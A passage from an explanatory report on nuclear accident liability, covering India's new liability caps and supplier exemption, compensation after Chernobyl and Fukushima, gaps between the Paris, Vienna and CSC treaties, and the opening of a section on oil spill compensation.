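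The highest cap is twice the old one, but it applies only to very large reactors, those above 3,600 thermal megawatts. That is about 1,200 megawatts of electricity, since a reactor turns roughly a third of its heat into electricity. Reactors that produce between about 500 and 1,200 megawatts of electricity keep the old cap of 1,500 crore, and smaller ones get a lower cap. For a 40-megawatt reactor, the cap falls from 1,500 crore to 100 crore.

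CSIS converts the range to between 12 million and 360 million dollars and calls it consistent with the Paris and Vienna Conventions. The protection of suppliers does match those treaties, but India's highest cap is only about half the amended Paris Convention's ordinary minimum of 700 million euros.

The Indian government pays compensation above the operator's cap until the total reaches 300 million SDRs. Beyond that, according to The Indian Express, victims have no claim against anyone under the Act. The Financial Express reported in *From 8.78 GW to 100 GW* that the government also plans a Nuclear Liability Fund, financed by a levy on electricity sales. Electricity customers would then bear part of a cost that section 17(b) could have placed on a supplier.

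Supporters argue that India needs outside companies and their money. The government wants to increase nuclear capacity from about 9 gigawatts to 100 by 2047. Mohanty expects private companies to provide 30 gigawatts of this, at a cost of 7.5 trillion rupees. The government calls its new liability rules "pragmatic". Supporters can also argue that if section 17(b) mainly kept vendors from building American and French reactors in India, it did not make those reactors any safer.

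Critics answer that the government has removed the supplier's liability while letting profit-seeking companies operate reactors. Manish Tewari, an opposition member of parliament, objected to combining private operators with limited liability and restricted access to the courts. CSIS welcomes the reform but concedes that the caps may be too low for a catastrophic accident. An operator can still demand a right of recourse in its contract, but a country that changed its law to attract vendors may struggle to insist on one.

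### The challenge in court and the wait for contracts

E.A.S. Sarma, a retired civil servant, and five scientists challenged the Act in the Supreme Court, which agreed in February 2026 to examine their petition. Their lawyer, Prashant Bhushan, argues that the caps and the exemption for suppliers both violate the 1987 ruling that hazardous industries have unlimited liability.

The judges have shown little interest in rewriting the government's policy. In May they called the decision to limit suppliers' liability a matter of "fiscal policy", according to the Hindustan Times' *Supreme Court agrees to examine plea on SHANTI Act*. But they also said the Act did not remove constitutional courts' power to award compensation. Chief Justice Surya Kant repeated the point on 17 August, saying that a cap set by Parliament "does not bar the court", as Roy reported in *Courts can override liability caps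 under SHANTI Act for nuclear accidents*.

These were remarks during a hearing, and the court has not decided whether the Act is valid. According to The Indian Express' *Are courts precluded from granting fair compensation for nuclear mishaps*, the court asked the government to respond on only two questions, whether courts may award more than the caps and how the government appoints the nuclear regulator. Neither question is directly about whether Parliament may exempt suppliers.

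The first question could still affect suppliers, because someone has to pay whatever a court awards above the cap. The Chief Justice mentioned the government's liability, while the petitioners want a way to recover the full cost from operators and suppliers, according to The Free Press Journal's *Parliament’s Liability Cap Does Not Bar Courts From Granting Fair Compensation*. If the court accepted the petitioners' approach, suppliers would face much of the uncertainty they disliked in section 46.

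It is also unclear how much of the Act is in force. Chambers, a legal publisher, explains that under the Act's terms it takes effect on dates the government appoints, which may differ between provisions. Norton Rose Fulbright says the Act took effect on 21 December 2025, but that was the day the government published it in the official gazette. In late October 2026, the Indian law firm King, Stubb & Kasiva, in *Small Modular Reactors In India* (2026), still advised companies to check the commencement notices and the final rules.

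The government published draft rules on 14 August 2026 and took comments until 4 September. American companies prepared a joint submission after an industry briefing that covered liability, according to The New Indian Express' *US nuclear industry set to make detailed submissions to India* (2026). Private companies' licence applications cannot be considered until the rules are final. In July, the government told Parliament that it had granted no private licences.

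Foreign sales do not appear to have followed either. Mohanty said in October that companies were still assessing reactor technologies and possible partners. In November, Jiji Press' *Little Progress Seen in Japan's Nuclear Plant Exports to India* reported no concrete progress on Japanese exports, despite the new law. This is weak evidence that the reform has failed, because Mohanty estimates that a plant takes five to seven years to build, and companies would be unwise to sign before they know the rules.

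Protecting suppliers from claims removes one obstacle to selling reactors to India, but the high price of nuclear power remains another. CSIS compares recent Indian prices of 3.1 to 3.5 rupees per kilowatt-hour for solar power with storage to more than six rupees for nuclear power.

### The American plan to charge suppliers

When a country such as India adopts the treaty rules, American vendors can sell there with less fear of lawsuits. In return, the US government may have to contribute to the CSC's international fund after an accident in another member state. American reactors have roughly 300,000 megawatts of thermal power, so the formula puts the contribution at about 90 million SDRs for the reactors alone, before the ceiling applies.

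In section 934 of the Energy Independence and Security Act of 2007, Congress required American nuclear suppliers to pay the United States' contribution after an accident abroad. The Department of Energy would divide the bill among them by a formula based on the risk of what each company supplies. For accidents covered by the Price-Anderson Act, the contribution would come from funds under that act instead.

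The plan answers the complaint that suppliers get their protection free, but it does little to make them careful, because the charge would not depend on whose part failed. Two valve makers with the same sales would owe the same amount even if only one tested its valves thoroughly. Suppliers would also have to estimate a bill that depends on accidents at plants they do not run, and foreign competitors would not owe the American charge.

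The Department of Energy proposed rules for the scheme in December 2014. A decade later, it had not issued final rules, so suppliers had a legal duty to pay but no settled way to calculate how much.

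## Who paid the victims of Chernobyl and Fukushima?

On 26 April 1986, operators at the Chernobyl nuclear plant in Soviet Ukraine ran a test to see how long a reactor would keep producing electricity after a power cut. They had switched off the emergency cooling system, against Soviet safety rules, and two explosions blew the roof off the reactor building. Radioactive material escaped for more than ten days. Wind and rain carried it across Europe, where it contaminated farmers' pastures, as in the example of the dairy farmer.

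She had a claim because both countries in her example belonged to the Paris Convention. *International Nuclear Law in the Post-Chernobyl Period* (OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and IAEA, 2006) explains that the Soviet Union had joined neither that treaty nor the Vienna Convention and had no nuclear liability law of its own. Soviet victims depended on their government's willingness to pay. Foreign victims had to turn to ordinary law or to their own governments.

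### Losses outside the Soviet Union

In a June 1987 survey, the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency reported no significant personal injury from radiation outside the Soviet Union. The losses there were economic, mostly from measures to keep people from eating contaminated food. West German authorities advised farmers to keep cows off fresh grass, so milk producers had to buy fodder. Vegetable growers destroyed spinach they could not sell. In Sweden, the fallout affected about 125,000 cows on 6,000 farms. It also contaminated the lichen that reindeer eat, and the Swedish government paid owners the market value of each carcass over its radiation limit. Britain restricted the movement and slaughter of sheep in parts of Wales, Scotland and Cumbria. During the wait, some lambs grew too fat to qualify for a European subsidy, and the government made up the difference.

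The agency collected these provisional figures for what governments paid or set aside.

| Country | Amount | Source of the money |
|---|---|---|
| West Germany | 500 million marks | Atomic Energy Act and special guidelines |
| Austria | 1.5 billion schillings | Federal disaster fund |
| Italy | 500 billion lire | Act of August 1986 |
| Sweden | 250 million kronor | Special budget allocation |
| United Kingdom | 4.3 million pounds | Civil contingency fund |

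These payments did not always cover the whole loss. Austria, for example, estimated its damage at two billion schillings, a third more than it made available for payments.

Only West Germany paid under a nuclear liability law. Its Atomic Energy Act entitled people harmed by a foreign accident to German public money, up to one billion marks in total, if foreign law gave them much less than German law would. About half of the 500 million marks it paid was paid under the Act, according to workshop proceedings that the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency published in 2003. The government paid the other half to prevent hardship, though it had no legal duty to. Dairies, travel agencies and some farmers had come close to bankruptcy, but German law would not normally compensate them because they had suffered neither injury nor damage to property.

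The German scheme was fast but expensive to run. By 10 September 1986, less than five months after the accident, officials had processed almost all of about 300,000 applications and ordered payments of about 280 million marks. At the insurance industry's estimate of 500 marks per claim, administration alone would have cost 150 million marks. A German delegate at the workshop pointed out that this was more than some countries' entire liability amount. Some losses also lasted much longer than planned for. In 2001, Germany was still paying hunters for wild boar and deer too radioactive to eat.

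### Why governments did not take Moscow to court

Western governments had a respectable legal argument against the Soviet Union. In the Trail Smelter case, an arbitration tribunal held Canada responsible in 1941 for damage to forests in the United States by fumes from a private smelter. It said no state may let its territory be used to cause serious injury by fumes in another state, if clear and convincing evidence proves the injury. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for failing to warn British warships about mines in its waters. The Soviet Union had been slow to warn its neighbours and had acknowledged that the plant's staff were negligent. Having to prove a lack of reasonable care was therefore less of an obstacle than it would be after an accident at a well-run plant.

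Malone concluded in *The Chernobyl Accident*, a 1987 legal analysis, that the Soviet Union was certainly responsible under international law, but she thought recovering compensation was uncertain and enforcement close to impossible. An international court cannot hear a case against a state that has not consented. The Trail Smelter tribunal could decide its case because Canada and the United States had agreed by treaty to arbitrate the dispute, but the Soviet Union had made no such agreement.

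Austria and Britain made claims to protect their legal positions, but the Soviet Union rejected them. It said the radioactivity came from Western installations, which scientists could have refuted fairly easily. It also said Western authorities had caused the losses themselves by banning food and restricting grazing.

The argument about Western precautions was harder to dismiss. Norbert Pelzer, a German nuclear lawyer, answered it in an article that the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency published in translation. He argued that a ban on contaminated milk prevents illness at the expense of lost income, which is a smaller harm, and so reduces what the responsible party has to pay. In his view, the accident remains the cause of the loss as long as the ban is a reasonable way to protect people, but he accepted that excessive precautions break the causal link. West German states had set different limits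 after Chernobyl, and some farmers could not sell uncontaminated food. The Soviet Union could have disputed many individual items of loss even if it had accepted responsibility in principle.

Pelzer saw that the problem would remain under a treaty. If an accident in France led Germany to set stricter limits on radioactivity in food than the international ones, a French court hearing the claims under the Paris Convention could reject claims for losses caused only by the stricter limits. The German government would then have to compensate its farmers.

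British ministers also hesitated, Malone reports, because a successful claim would set a precedent that Scandinavian countries could use to claim for acid rain from Britain. A similar worry probably influenced other countries that had reactors or exported air pollution. In May 1986, international lawyers quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Probably Not Required to Pay Damages, Law Experts Say* thought compensation was unlikely, though they suggested that Moscow might pay voluntarily to improve its image. The Library of Congress later doubted that the Soviet Union would ever reimburse a foreign state. No government took the dispute to an international court.

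### Private claims against the Soviet Union

Individual victims could sue without waiting for their governments, but few had claims large enough to make it worthwhile. An Italian farmer sued the Soviet Union in Italy for 730 dollars, and a Belgian farmer announced a claim for 1,500 dollars. Lawyers and expert evidence for even a simple case would have cost more than either claim.

German courts had refused to grant the Soviet Union immunity from such suits, but a claimant who won would still have needed to find Soviet property that a court could seize, and states generally keep a separate immunity for property they use for public purposes. In Austria, a resident seeking damages for injury to health argued that Austrian courts could hear the case because the Soviet Union owned property there. The *Radiation Contamination Claim Case* (1991), a published report of the proceedings, shows that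 the dispute extended to the Soviet embassy and a cultural institute, and to whether the claimant could reasonably have been expected to sue in the Soviet Union.

A treaty would not have solved this problem. The Paris and Vienna Conventions bar states from claiming immunity, but INLEX notes that the bar does not cover the seizure of property, so a state that refuses to pay can still make a judgment hard to collect.

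### The treaties that followed

After Chernobyl, governments first dealt with the lack of warning. The IAEA's pre-1986 guidelines on reporting accidents and helping other countries were not binding. In only about a month, 62 states negotiated two conventions on these subjects, which opened for signature on 26 September 1986.

The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident requires a state to report the nature, time and location of an accident to the IAEA and to countries that it may affect. The duty applies only if radioactive material may cross a border and be significant for another state's safety, and the country where the accident happened makes that judgment. Pelzer points out in the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and IAEA volume that the Soviet Union had denied any harmful release abroad. It could probably have done the same under the new convention and lawfully stayed silent.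 The companion convention on assistance commits states to cooperate when one of them needs emergency help, but neither convention compensates victims.

The liability treaties took much longer to revise. In 1988, states agreed on a Joint Protocol linking the Paris and Vienna Conventions, which lets victims in one treaty's member countries claim after an accident in the other's. An IAEA committee began work in 1990 on what became the CSC and the 1997 protocol to the Vienna Convention, and negotiators began revising the Paris and Brussels conventions in 1998. Russia, which had inherited most of the Soviet nuclear industry, signed the Vienna Convention only in May 1996, according to the environmental group Bellona (2005).

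The negotiators reviewed strict liability, channeling and compulsory insurance and decided that Chernobyl gave them no reason to abandon any of them. They raised the liability amounts and extended the treaties to more victims and more types of damage. Chernobyl had not really tested the basic design, since none of the treaties' rules had applied there. The first large test of unlimited operator liability was Fukushima, and Japan had not joined the treaties at the time.

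### How Japan kept the operator solvent

On 11 March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami cut off cooling at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. More than 150,000 people left their homes. Japan was not a party to any nuclear liability convention, but its own 1961 law contained much of the treaty design. It made the operator, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), solely liable without proof of fault, and it set no cap on that liability.

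The law contained an exception for exceptionally severe natural disasters, and this was one of the largest earthquakes ever recorded. The government concluded that the exception did not apply, and TEPCO paid without relying on it. If a court had accepted such a defence, victims would have had no claim against the operator or, because of channeling, against its suppliers.

TEPCO had to hold only 120 billion yen of insurance or other security for the site. Private insurers did not cover earthquakes and tsunamis, so the state paid that sum under an indemnity contract for which TEPCO had been paying fees. By February 2016, individuals had submitted more than two million claims. By the mid-2020s, TEPCO had paid out more than 11 trillion yen, including money for decontamination. In December 2023, the government estimated that compensation alone would eventually reach 9.2 trillion yen, of which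 the compulsory security covers 1.3%. The government's estimate for the whole accident, including decontamination, waste storage and dismantling the reactors, was 23.4 trillion yen.

No electricity company could have paid these sums from its own assets. Bankruptcy would also have hurt victims, because Japanese law gave holders of TEPCO's bonds priority over them. Parliament therefore created the state-backed Nuclear Damage Liability Facilitation Fund in August 2011.

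1. The government gives the fund special bonds, which the fund can exchange for cash when TEPCO needs money.
2. The fund passes the cash to TEPCO as a grant. Because TEPCO does not record the grant as a loan, its debts do not exceed its assets.
3. TEPCO assesses the claims and pays the victims.
4. TEPCO and Japan's other nuclear operators make yearly contributions to the fund, and TEPCO pays an extra amount when its profits allow. The fund uses this money to repay the government over several decades.

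In 2012, the fund also bought one trillion yen of new TEPCO shares, which put the company under state control. The state pays the interest on the money it advances, and operators can pass much of their contributions on to electricity customers. TEPCO remains legally liable, but other companies, their customers and taxpayers bear a large part of the cost. Existing shareholders lost most of their investment, though a bankruptcy would probably have wiped them out. Bondholders received their money in full.

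In the proceedings from 2003, the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency had already listed Japan among the countries where the government might have to pay the difference if claims exceeded an operator's security. But Japan had not arranged before the accident how much the government would pay or where the money would come from. The fund resembles the treaties' top-up funds, except that other operators learned what they would owe for TEPCO's accident only after it happened.

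### The claims against the reactor makers

In 2014, thousands of people in Japan and abroad sued General Electric, Toshiba and Hitachi, which had supplied the Fukushima reactors. Each claimant asked for only 100 yen, because the purpose was to challenge channeling. They argued that protecting the suppliers from liability violated the Japanese constitution. The Tokyo District Court rejected the argument and dismissed the case in July 2016, and the claimants lost their appeals.

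The ruling probably cost victims little money, because TEPCO was paying compensation with the state's help. But it meant no court examined whether the reactor design had contributed to the accident. People who wanted the suppliers held accountable for their role had to rely on official inquiries.

Hundreds of American sailors who had taken part in the relief operation sued TEPCO and General Electric in California. An appeals court allowed the case to continue in 2017, but a judge dismissed it two years later, and an appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2020. The claim against General Electric failed because the court applied Japanese law, which protects suppliers. If Japan and the United States had both been bound by the CSC in 2011, the sailors would have had to sue in Japan from the start, and TEPCO and General Electric would have avoided years of litigation.

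### What the treaty money would have covered

The table compares the cost of the two accidents with the amounts in the treaties. It converts Special Drawing Rights at the rate of March 2006, yen at 160 to the euro, and the older European currencies at the rates fixed when the euro replaced them. It does not adjust for inflation, so it understates the Chernobyl figure.

| Sum | Millions of euros |
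|---|---|
| Most that an operator owed under the 1982 Paris text | 18 |
| Total under the 1982 Brussels text | 357 |
| Set aside by West Germany, Austria and Italy after Chernobyl | 620 |
| Operator's minimum under the current Paris text | 700 |
| Total under the current Brussels text | 1,500 |
| Expected compensation for Fukushima, without decontamination | 57,500 |

Even if the Soviet Union had joined the Vienna Convention before 1986, farmers in West Germany would have had no claim under it. West Germany belonged to the Paris Convention, and neither treaty yet covered victims in the other's member countries.

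If the 1982 text of the Paris Convention had applied, the farmers would have had a claim, but they would have shared at most 18 million euros with victims in the Soviet Union, where the accident had already cost about three billion dollars by September 1986. If the court had divided the money in proportion to losses, counting only those in the Soviet Union, a farmer who had lost 40,000 euros would have received less than 300. The Soviet Union's absence from the convention deprived foreign victims of a legal right, but the low cap would have made that right almost worthless. The current Paris minimum would have covered the 620 million euros in the table if nobody in the Soviet Union had claimed.

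Membership would have mattered much less to victims in Japan, whose national law already gave them a claim against the operator, but a cap on the operator's liability would have mattered a great deal. The 700 million euros that the Paris Convention now requires equals 112 billion yen, slightly less than the security TEPCO already held, and the full Brussels total would cover less than 3% of the expected compensation. Japan could have joined either convention and kept unlimited liability, but the treaties would not have obliged it to provide the rest of the money. The government might have paid victims anyway, as Western governments did after Chernobyl, but victims did not have to depend on this because TEPCO's liability was unlimited.

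A very large accident in one treaty member that contaminates another could still lead to a dispute between their governments. Suttenberg (2016) considers a French accident that contaminates Germany, and expects that the clean-up could cost more than the operator's insurance and assets combined. Germany could then pay the rest itself or bring a claim against France under general international law. Suttenberg thinks Germany should win, but probably only after years of complicated proceedings.

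## Which states joined the nuclear conventions, and what happens to victims in the gaps?

Whether the dairy farmer can use these rules depends on which treaties her country and the reactor's country have joined. Two countries can each belong to a nuclear liability convention and still have no obligations toward each other's victims. Lawyers say two countries have "treaty relations" when the same liability rules bind them toward each other.

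### Who belongs to what

The Paris Convention has 16 members, mostly in western Europe, and 13 of them have also joined the Brussels convention. The counts come from *Contracting Parties to the Paris Convention review implementation and nuclear liability issues* (2026), a Nuclear Energy Agency report on an April 2026 meeting.

The Vienna Convention of 1963 has many more members. The NEA's *Vienna Convention on Civil Liability for Nuclear Damage (Vienna Convention)* lists 48, but only 12 of them have an operating nuclear power plant. The IAEA's *Protocol to Amend the Vienna Convention on Civil Liability for Nuclear Damage* (2024) lists only 17 parties, as of April 2024, to the 1997 protocol that raised the liability amounts. Czechia and Hungary, which both run reactors, had signed that protocol but not ratified it.

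The NEA's *Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage (CSC)* lists 12 members of the CSC: Argentina, Benin, Canada, Ghana, India, Japan, Montenegro, Morocco, Romania, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States.

The Dutch Treaty Database's *Joint Protocol relating to the application of the Vienna Convention* lists 36 parties to the 1988 Joint Protocol, which links the Paris and Vienna Conventions. They include 14 of the 16 Paris states. The other two, Portugal and the United Kingdom, signed it in 1988 but have not ratified it. Vienna states that have not joined include Russia, Belarus, Armenia, Brazil, Mexico and Argentina, all of which run reactors.

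The table shows where the main reactor states stand.

| State | Treaties in force | Treaty relations with |
|---|---|---|
| United States, Canada, Japan, India | CSC | The other CSC members |
| France | Paris, Brussels, Joint Protocol | Paris members, and Vienna members that have joined the Joint Protocol |
| United Kingdom | Paris, Brussels, CSC | Paris members and CSC members |
| Russia | Vienna (1963) | The other Vienna members |
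| China, South Korea | None | Nobody |

Roughly four fifths of the world's reactors are in countries that belong to at least one of these treaties. The Paris states have 92 of the 415 reactors in operation, according to the NEA. The IAEA put the CSC's share at about 190 reactors, or 45%, once the United Kingdom joined, in an announcement reprinted by Energy Jobline (2025). Both figures include the British reactors. Counting the British reactors only once, members of the two treaties have about two thirds of the total. Most of the other reactors in treaty countries are in Vienna members outside the CSC, mainly Russia and Ukraine. The four-fifths estimate is rough, partly because the two agencies may count idle reactors differently. Most of the reactors outside every treaty are in China and South Korea.

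This share is a poor guide to whether a particular victim has a claim. For example, it includes every Russian reactor, although Russia has no nuclear liability treaty with neighbouring Finland or Norway.

### When both countries belong to the same treaty

If the reactor is in France and the farmer's pasture is in Germany, she has the best protection any of the treaties offers, because both countries belong to the Paris and Brussels conventions. A French court hears her case under the Paris Convention and applies French law to whatever the treaty leaves open. German courts must enforce the French judgment. At least 1.5 billion euros is available for all the victims together.

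The last 300 million euros of that sum comes from all the Brussels states, which are still working out how to tell when they owe it. At the April 2026 meeting, a working group presented a note on how to monitor whether the operator's money and the French state's money have run out. After an accident, with hundreds of thousands of claims undecided, a court might not know for years how much of those first two layers the claims would use up. The farmer would have a clear right to the money but would not know when it would be paid.

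### When the Joint Protocol links two treaties

If the pasture were in Czechia, which belongs to the Vienna Convention, the farmer would also have to sue in France, under the Paris Convention and French law, just as the German farmer does. France and Czechia have both joined the Joint Protocol, so Czech victims of this accident are treated as if their country belonged to the Paris Convention. Only the convention of the country where the reactor stands applies, which prevents two courts from applying two sets of rules to the same accident.

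However, less money is available to her. She can claim on the operator's 700 million euros but not on the two public layers above it, because Czechia is outside the Brussels convention. Even the 700 million could be reduced. When France joined the Joint Protocol, it reserved the right to limit what a French operator owes for damage in a Vienna state to the amount that state's law would provide for damage in France. If Czech law capped its operators' liability for damage in France at 300 million euros, France could apply the same cap to its operator's liability for damage in Czechia.

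Belgium and Switzerland made similar reservations. Because Swiss operators have unlimited liability, the same accident could give a Swiss farmer an unlimited claim and a farmer in a Vienna state with a low cap a limited one. The reservations put pressure on Vienna states to raise their caps, but the losses fall on farmers who have no say in their country's cap.

If the accident happens in Czechia and the pasture is in Germany, a Czech court hears the case under the Vienna Convention and Czech law. Czechia had not ratified the 1997 protocol by April 2024, so the treaty guarantees only the 1963 minimum of five million dollars, valued in gold, though Czech law can require more. The Joint Protocol therefore lets the German farmer claim compensation, but it doesn't entitle her to the amounts that her own country's treaty would require.

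The Protocol has nonetheless closed part of the gap that Chernobyl exposed. Ukraine joined it in 2000, and a German farmer would now have a treaty claim after an accident there.

### When no treaty connects the two countries

A farmer in Finland would have no claim under the Vienna Convention after a nuclear accident in Russia. Russia belongs to that convention, but Finland belongs to the Paris Convention instead, and Russia has not joined the Joint Protocol that links the two. According to WNTI, the 1963 Vienna text covers only damage in Vienna states and on the high seas.

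She could sue in Finland under ordinary law, but it is uncertain whether the court would have jurisdiction, which country's law would apply and whether state immunity would block the claim. Even if she won, no nuclear treaty would oblige Russia to enforce the judgment. She could also sue in Russia and hope that its national law covers foreign victims. No treaty guarantees her any money, although the Finnish government could choose to compensate her.

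If the accident happened in Finland and the pasture were in Russia, the farmer could not know in advance whether she had a claim. When a nonmember country has nuclear installations, as Russia does, the amended Paris Convention covers damage there only if that country's law gives "equivalent reciprocal benefits". In April 2026, the Paris states were still discussing how to judge this.

An accident in China that contaminated South Korea would leave victims in much the same position. WNTI notes that both countries' national laws include the usual principles, such as strict liability for the operator. But a South Korean statute cannot make a Chinese court hear a South Korean farmer's claim or make a Chinese insurer pay it. The similar laws would help most if the two governments wanted to negotiate a settlement.

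### What countries without reactors would give up

A country without nuclear power can see joining as endorsing a subsidy for its neighbours' reactors, because its citizens could bear losses above the cap and it has no nuclear industry to benefit. Austria's liability law, which has no cap and allows claims against suppliers, fits this view. Austria and Luxembourg signed the Paris Convention and its first two protocols but, according to the NEA, have ratified none of them. Austria, Luxembourg, Ireland, Cyprus and Malta are the only European Union members outside both the Paris and Vienna Conventions, and none of them has a nuclear power plant.

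Some of these countries also have some protection without joining. The amended Paris Convention covers damage in nonmember countries that have no nuclear installations. If a British reactor contaminated Ireland, which has never joined, an Irish farmer could therefore claim on the operator's 700 million euros. She could also sue at home, because the treaty does not bind Irish courts, though she might then struggle to enforce the judgment in Britain. Austria's position is less certain. Its research reactor probably counts as a nuclear installation, and its law, which allows claims against suppliers, may not provide the reciprocal benefits the convention would then require.

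If Ireland joined both conventions, its victims could claim on the Brussels layers, worth up to another 800 million euros. A country with no reactors and 3% of the members' combined economic output would pay only about three million euros toward the joint layer after an accident. Financially, this looks like a good deal for a country downwind of British and French reactors. But Irish victims would lose the right to sue in Ireland, and their government would have to accept the cap as fair.

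The CSC's formula also requires payments from many countries without reactors. The Embassy of Ghana's *Ghana signs amendment to the convention on supplementary compensation* attributes low African participation to worries about such obligations. Benin, Ghana and Morocco are the only African countries that have joined.

The sums were small. According to the British Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Explanatory Memorandum on an Amendment to the Convention on Supplementary Compensation* (2026), Benin and Montenegro together would have owed 3,756 SDRs, about 4,000 pounds. With the figures in the earlier worked example, a richer country with a UN rate of 0.5% would owe about 220,000 SDRs. These countries probably objected more to the principle of paying for an industry they had decided to do without than to the amount.

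On 13 January 2026, the CSC's members agreed to drop the charge for every country without reactors. The *Amendment to the Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage* (Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, 2026) acknowledges that a global regime needs these countries as members. The amendment takes effect only when every member at that time has ratified it, so each country that joins before then adds another required ratification.

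### Large nuclear states and their own laws

The United States could not join the Paris or Vienna Convention without giving up economic channeling. The CSC allows economic channeling as an exception, but only under laws that were in force on 1 January 1995 and guarantee at least one billion SDRs for an accident at a power plant. That is more than three times what the CSC normally requires from a member's national layer.

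China and South Korea, whose laws already resemble the treaties, had no comparable obstacle, but they may see little to gain from joining. A country with 150,000 megawatts of thermal power would owe 45 million SDRs for its reactors after an accident abroad, before applying the CSC's ceiling. If the accident happened at home, its own victims could normally use only half of the international fund. China also depends less on foreign suppliers than India does, so it has less need to reassure them. South Korea has a stronger reason to join because its companies build reactors abroad and would benefit from protection against claims.

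### Rival systems and the British decision

Belonging to one treaty can also discourage a country from joining another. Countries in the Brussels convention already share a fund, and they would have to contribute to a second one if they joined the CSC. The Joint Protocol links only Paris and Vienna, so it would not help a French farmer harmed by an American accident. Some of the CSC's provisions also fall within the European Union's exclusive powers, so a member state needs the Council's permission to join, and the Council needs the European Parliament's consent.

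The United Kingdom, which had left the EU, was the first Paris state to join the CSC. The government put the treaty before Parliament in June 2025, and it took effect in the UK on 1 January 2026, together with changes to the Nuclear Installations Act 1965. The UK remains in the Paris and Brussels conventions. The government said in a ministerial statement on 13 October 2025 that treaty relations with the other 11 members would remove barriers to investment and help British exporters.

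The CSC benefits exporters. If a British valve failed in a Canadian reactor, a Canadian victim might previously have tried to sue the valve maker in a British court. Under the CSC, the victim can sue only the operator, and only in Canada. The British government also wants to reduce what it calls unchanneled claims, meaning those brought outside any nuclear liability treaty.

The nationality of the reactor supplier seems to influence which treaty the buying country chooses. Poland has awarded the contract for its first nuclear power plant to an American consortium. The European Parliament's *Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage and its amendment* (2026), which summarizes the proposal to let Poland and Lithuania join the CSC, gives the shared legal framework with the United States as one reason for Polish membership. Burkina Faso is planning nuclear power with Russia,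 and in January 2026 its legislature approved joining the Vienna Convention, to which Russia belongs. Nuclear Engineering International's *Burkina Faso steps into nuclear era* (2026) reported this as a formal accession, but the country is not among the 48 members the NEA lists for the convention. Two cases do not prove a pattern, but they suggest that satisfying a vendor can matter as much as protecting victims.

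### Is the CSC becoming a global regime?

Anthony Wetherall, who heads the nuclear and treaty law section at the IAEA, calls the CSC "an important building block" of a global regime. The description is fair because the CSC is the only treaty that connects countries in the Paris and Vienna systems with countries in neither. Under the CSC, a farmer in Romania, a Vienna state, would now have treaty rights after a nuclear accident in Britain, even though the United Kingdom never ratified the Joint Protocol.

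The CSC is not yet global. It has a quarter as many members as the Vienna Convention, and France, Russia, China and South Korea are outside it. Its coverage is also much better for reactors than for the people who live near them. The international fund pays only for damage in member countries and certain sea areas connected with them, and a member may also exclude nonmembers from its national layer of compensation unless another liability treaty forbids this. But the United States and Canada are the only two members that share a land border, so members such as India, Romania and Argentina have no land neighbours in the CSC. If an American reactor contaminated pasture in Mexico, which belongs only to the Vienna Convention, the farmer there would have to rely on ordinary law.

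Dropping the charge for countries without reactors could help most here, because it removes one reason for nuclear states' neighbours to stay out. It does not address Austria's objections to liability caps and supplier protection. If Poland and Lithuania join, they will be the second pair of members to share a land border.

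## How does the oil pollution regime share costs between shipowners and oil buyers?

After a tanker spill, the shipowner pays up to its cap. Companies that receive oil by sea, mainly refineries, power companies and storage terminals, pay for much of the rest through an international fund. In the nuclear treaties, governments provide the money above the operator's share.

### The wreck of the *Torrey Canyon*

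On 18 March 1967, the tanker *Torrey Canyon* ran aground off the south-western tip of England with about 119,000 tons of crude oil, which spread to beaches in Cornwall and Brittany. The ship flew the Liberian flag, an offshore company owned it, an American oil company had leased it, and BP had hired it for the voyage. The owner asked an American court to limit its liability to the value of what had survived, a single lifeboat worth $50. Britain and France had to seize a sister ship in foreign ports to press the owner, which settled with both governments in 1969 for a total of £3 million.

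Tanker owners and oil companies first shared spill costs through two industry agreements, which provided compensation while governments negotiated and ratified treaties. In the 1969 agreement, TOVALOP, tanker owners promised to repay governments' clean-up costs, up to 10 million dollars per spill. In the 1971 agreement, CRISTAL, oil companies added money as cargo owners. Both were voluntary, so a victim had no claim under them if the ship's owner or the oil company had not signed up. The industry ended both agreements in 1997.

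Governments disagreed over whether shipowners or cargo owners should pay. They adopted the CLC in November 1969, which made the shipowner liable, and the Fund Convention in 1971, which made the oil industry contribute. They agreed in the Fund Convention's preamble that the cost "should not exclusively be borne by the shipping industry". The original fund also repaid shipowners part of what they owed victims, but governments dropped this provision in 1992.

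Most of the current rules date from that 1992 revision, which took effect in 1996. *Liability and Compensation for Oil Pollution Damage* (2025), published by the International Oil Pollution Compensation Funds (IOPC Funds), which run the system, contains the full texts. A 2003 protocol created an optional Supplementary Fund for countries that wanted more money for their victims, and about 30 have joined.

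### The owner and the companies around it

Under the CLC, the ship's registered owner is strictly liable for pollution damage. A victim can find the owner in a ship register without working out who was directing the voyage. But the registered owner is often a company with a single ship and few other assets, so victims depend heavily on its insurance.

Under the CLC, victims cannot sue the crew, the pilot, the charterer, the ship's manager or operator, salvors, or anyone else who helps to prevent pollution. This protection ends if the person caused the damage on purpose, or recklessly and knowing that damage would probably result. Unlike the nuclear treaties, which protect everyone except the operator, the CLC protects only these groups, so a shipyard or the owner of another ship in a collision can still face claims under ordinary law. Courts have disagreed about whether it protects some other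 companies, notably in the *Erika* and *Prestige* cases.

The owner can also recover its payments from anyone responsible, even if no contract gives it that right. The Funds have similar rights. After the dredger *Vox Maxima* struck the tanker *Marine Honour* in Singapore in June 2024, the 1992 Fund decided to claim against the money that the dredger's owner and insurer had set aside for victims of the collision.

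The owner's cap is hard to break. Victims must prove that the owner personally intended the damage, or was reckless and knew that damage would probably result. A captain's recklessness is not enough. Even if they succeed, the insurer owes no more than the cap, so victims gain only if the owner has other assets. The 1969 treaty removed the cap whenever the owner was personally at fault, which was easier to prove. Victims got higher limits in return for the stricter test.

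The owner owes nothing if the damage resulted from war or an exceptional natural disaster, or if a saboteur or a government's faulty navigation lights caused all of it. But the 1992 Fund still pays in all these cases except war. It can also pay when nobody can identify the ship, if the victim can prove the oil came from a ship. Victims of sabotage therefore receive money from the oil industry, whereas the nuclear treaties make the operator pay after a terrorist attack.

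### Insurance checks and claims against insurers

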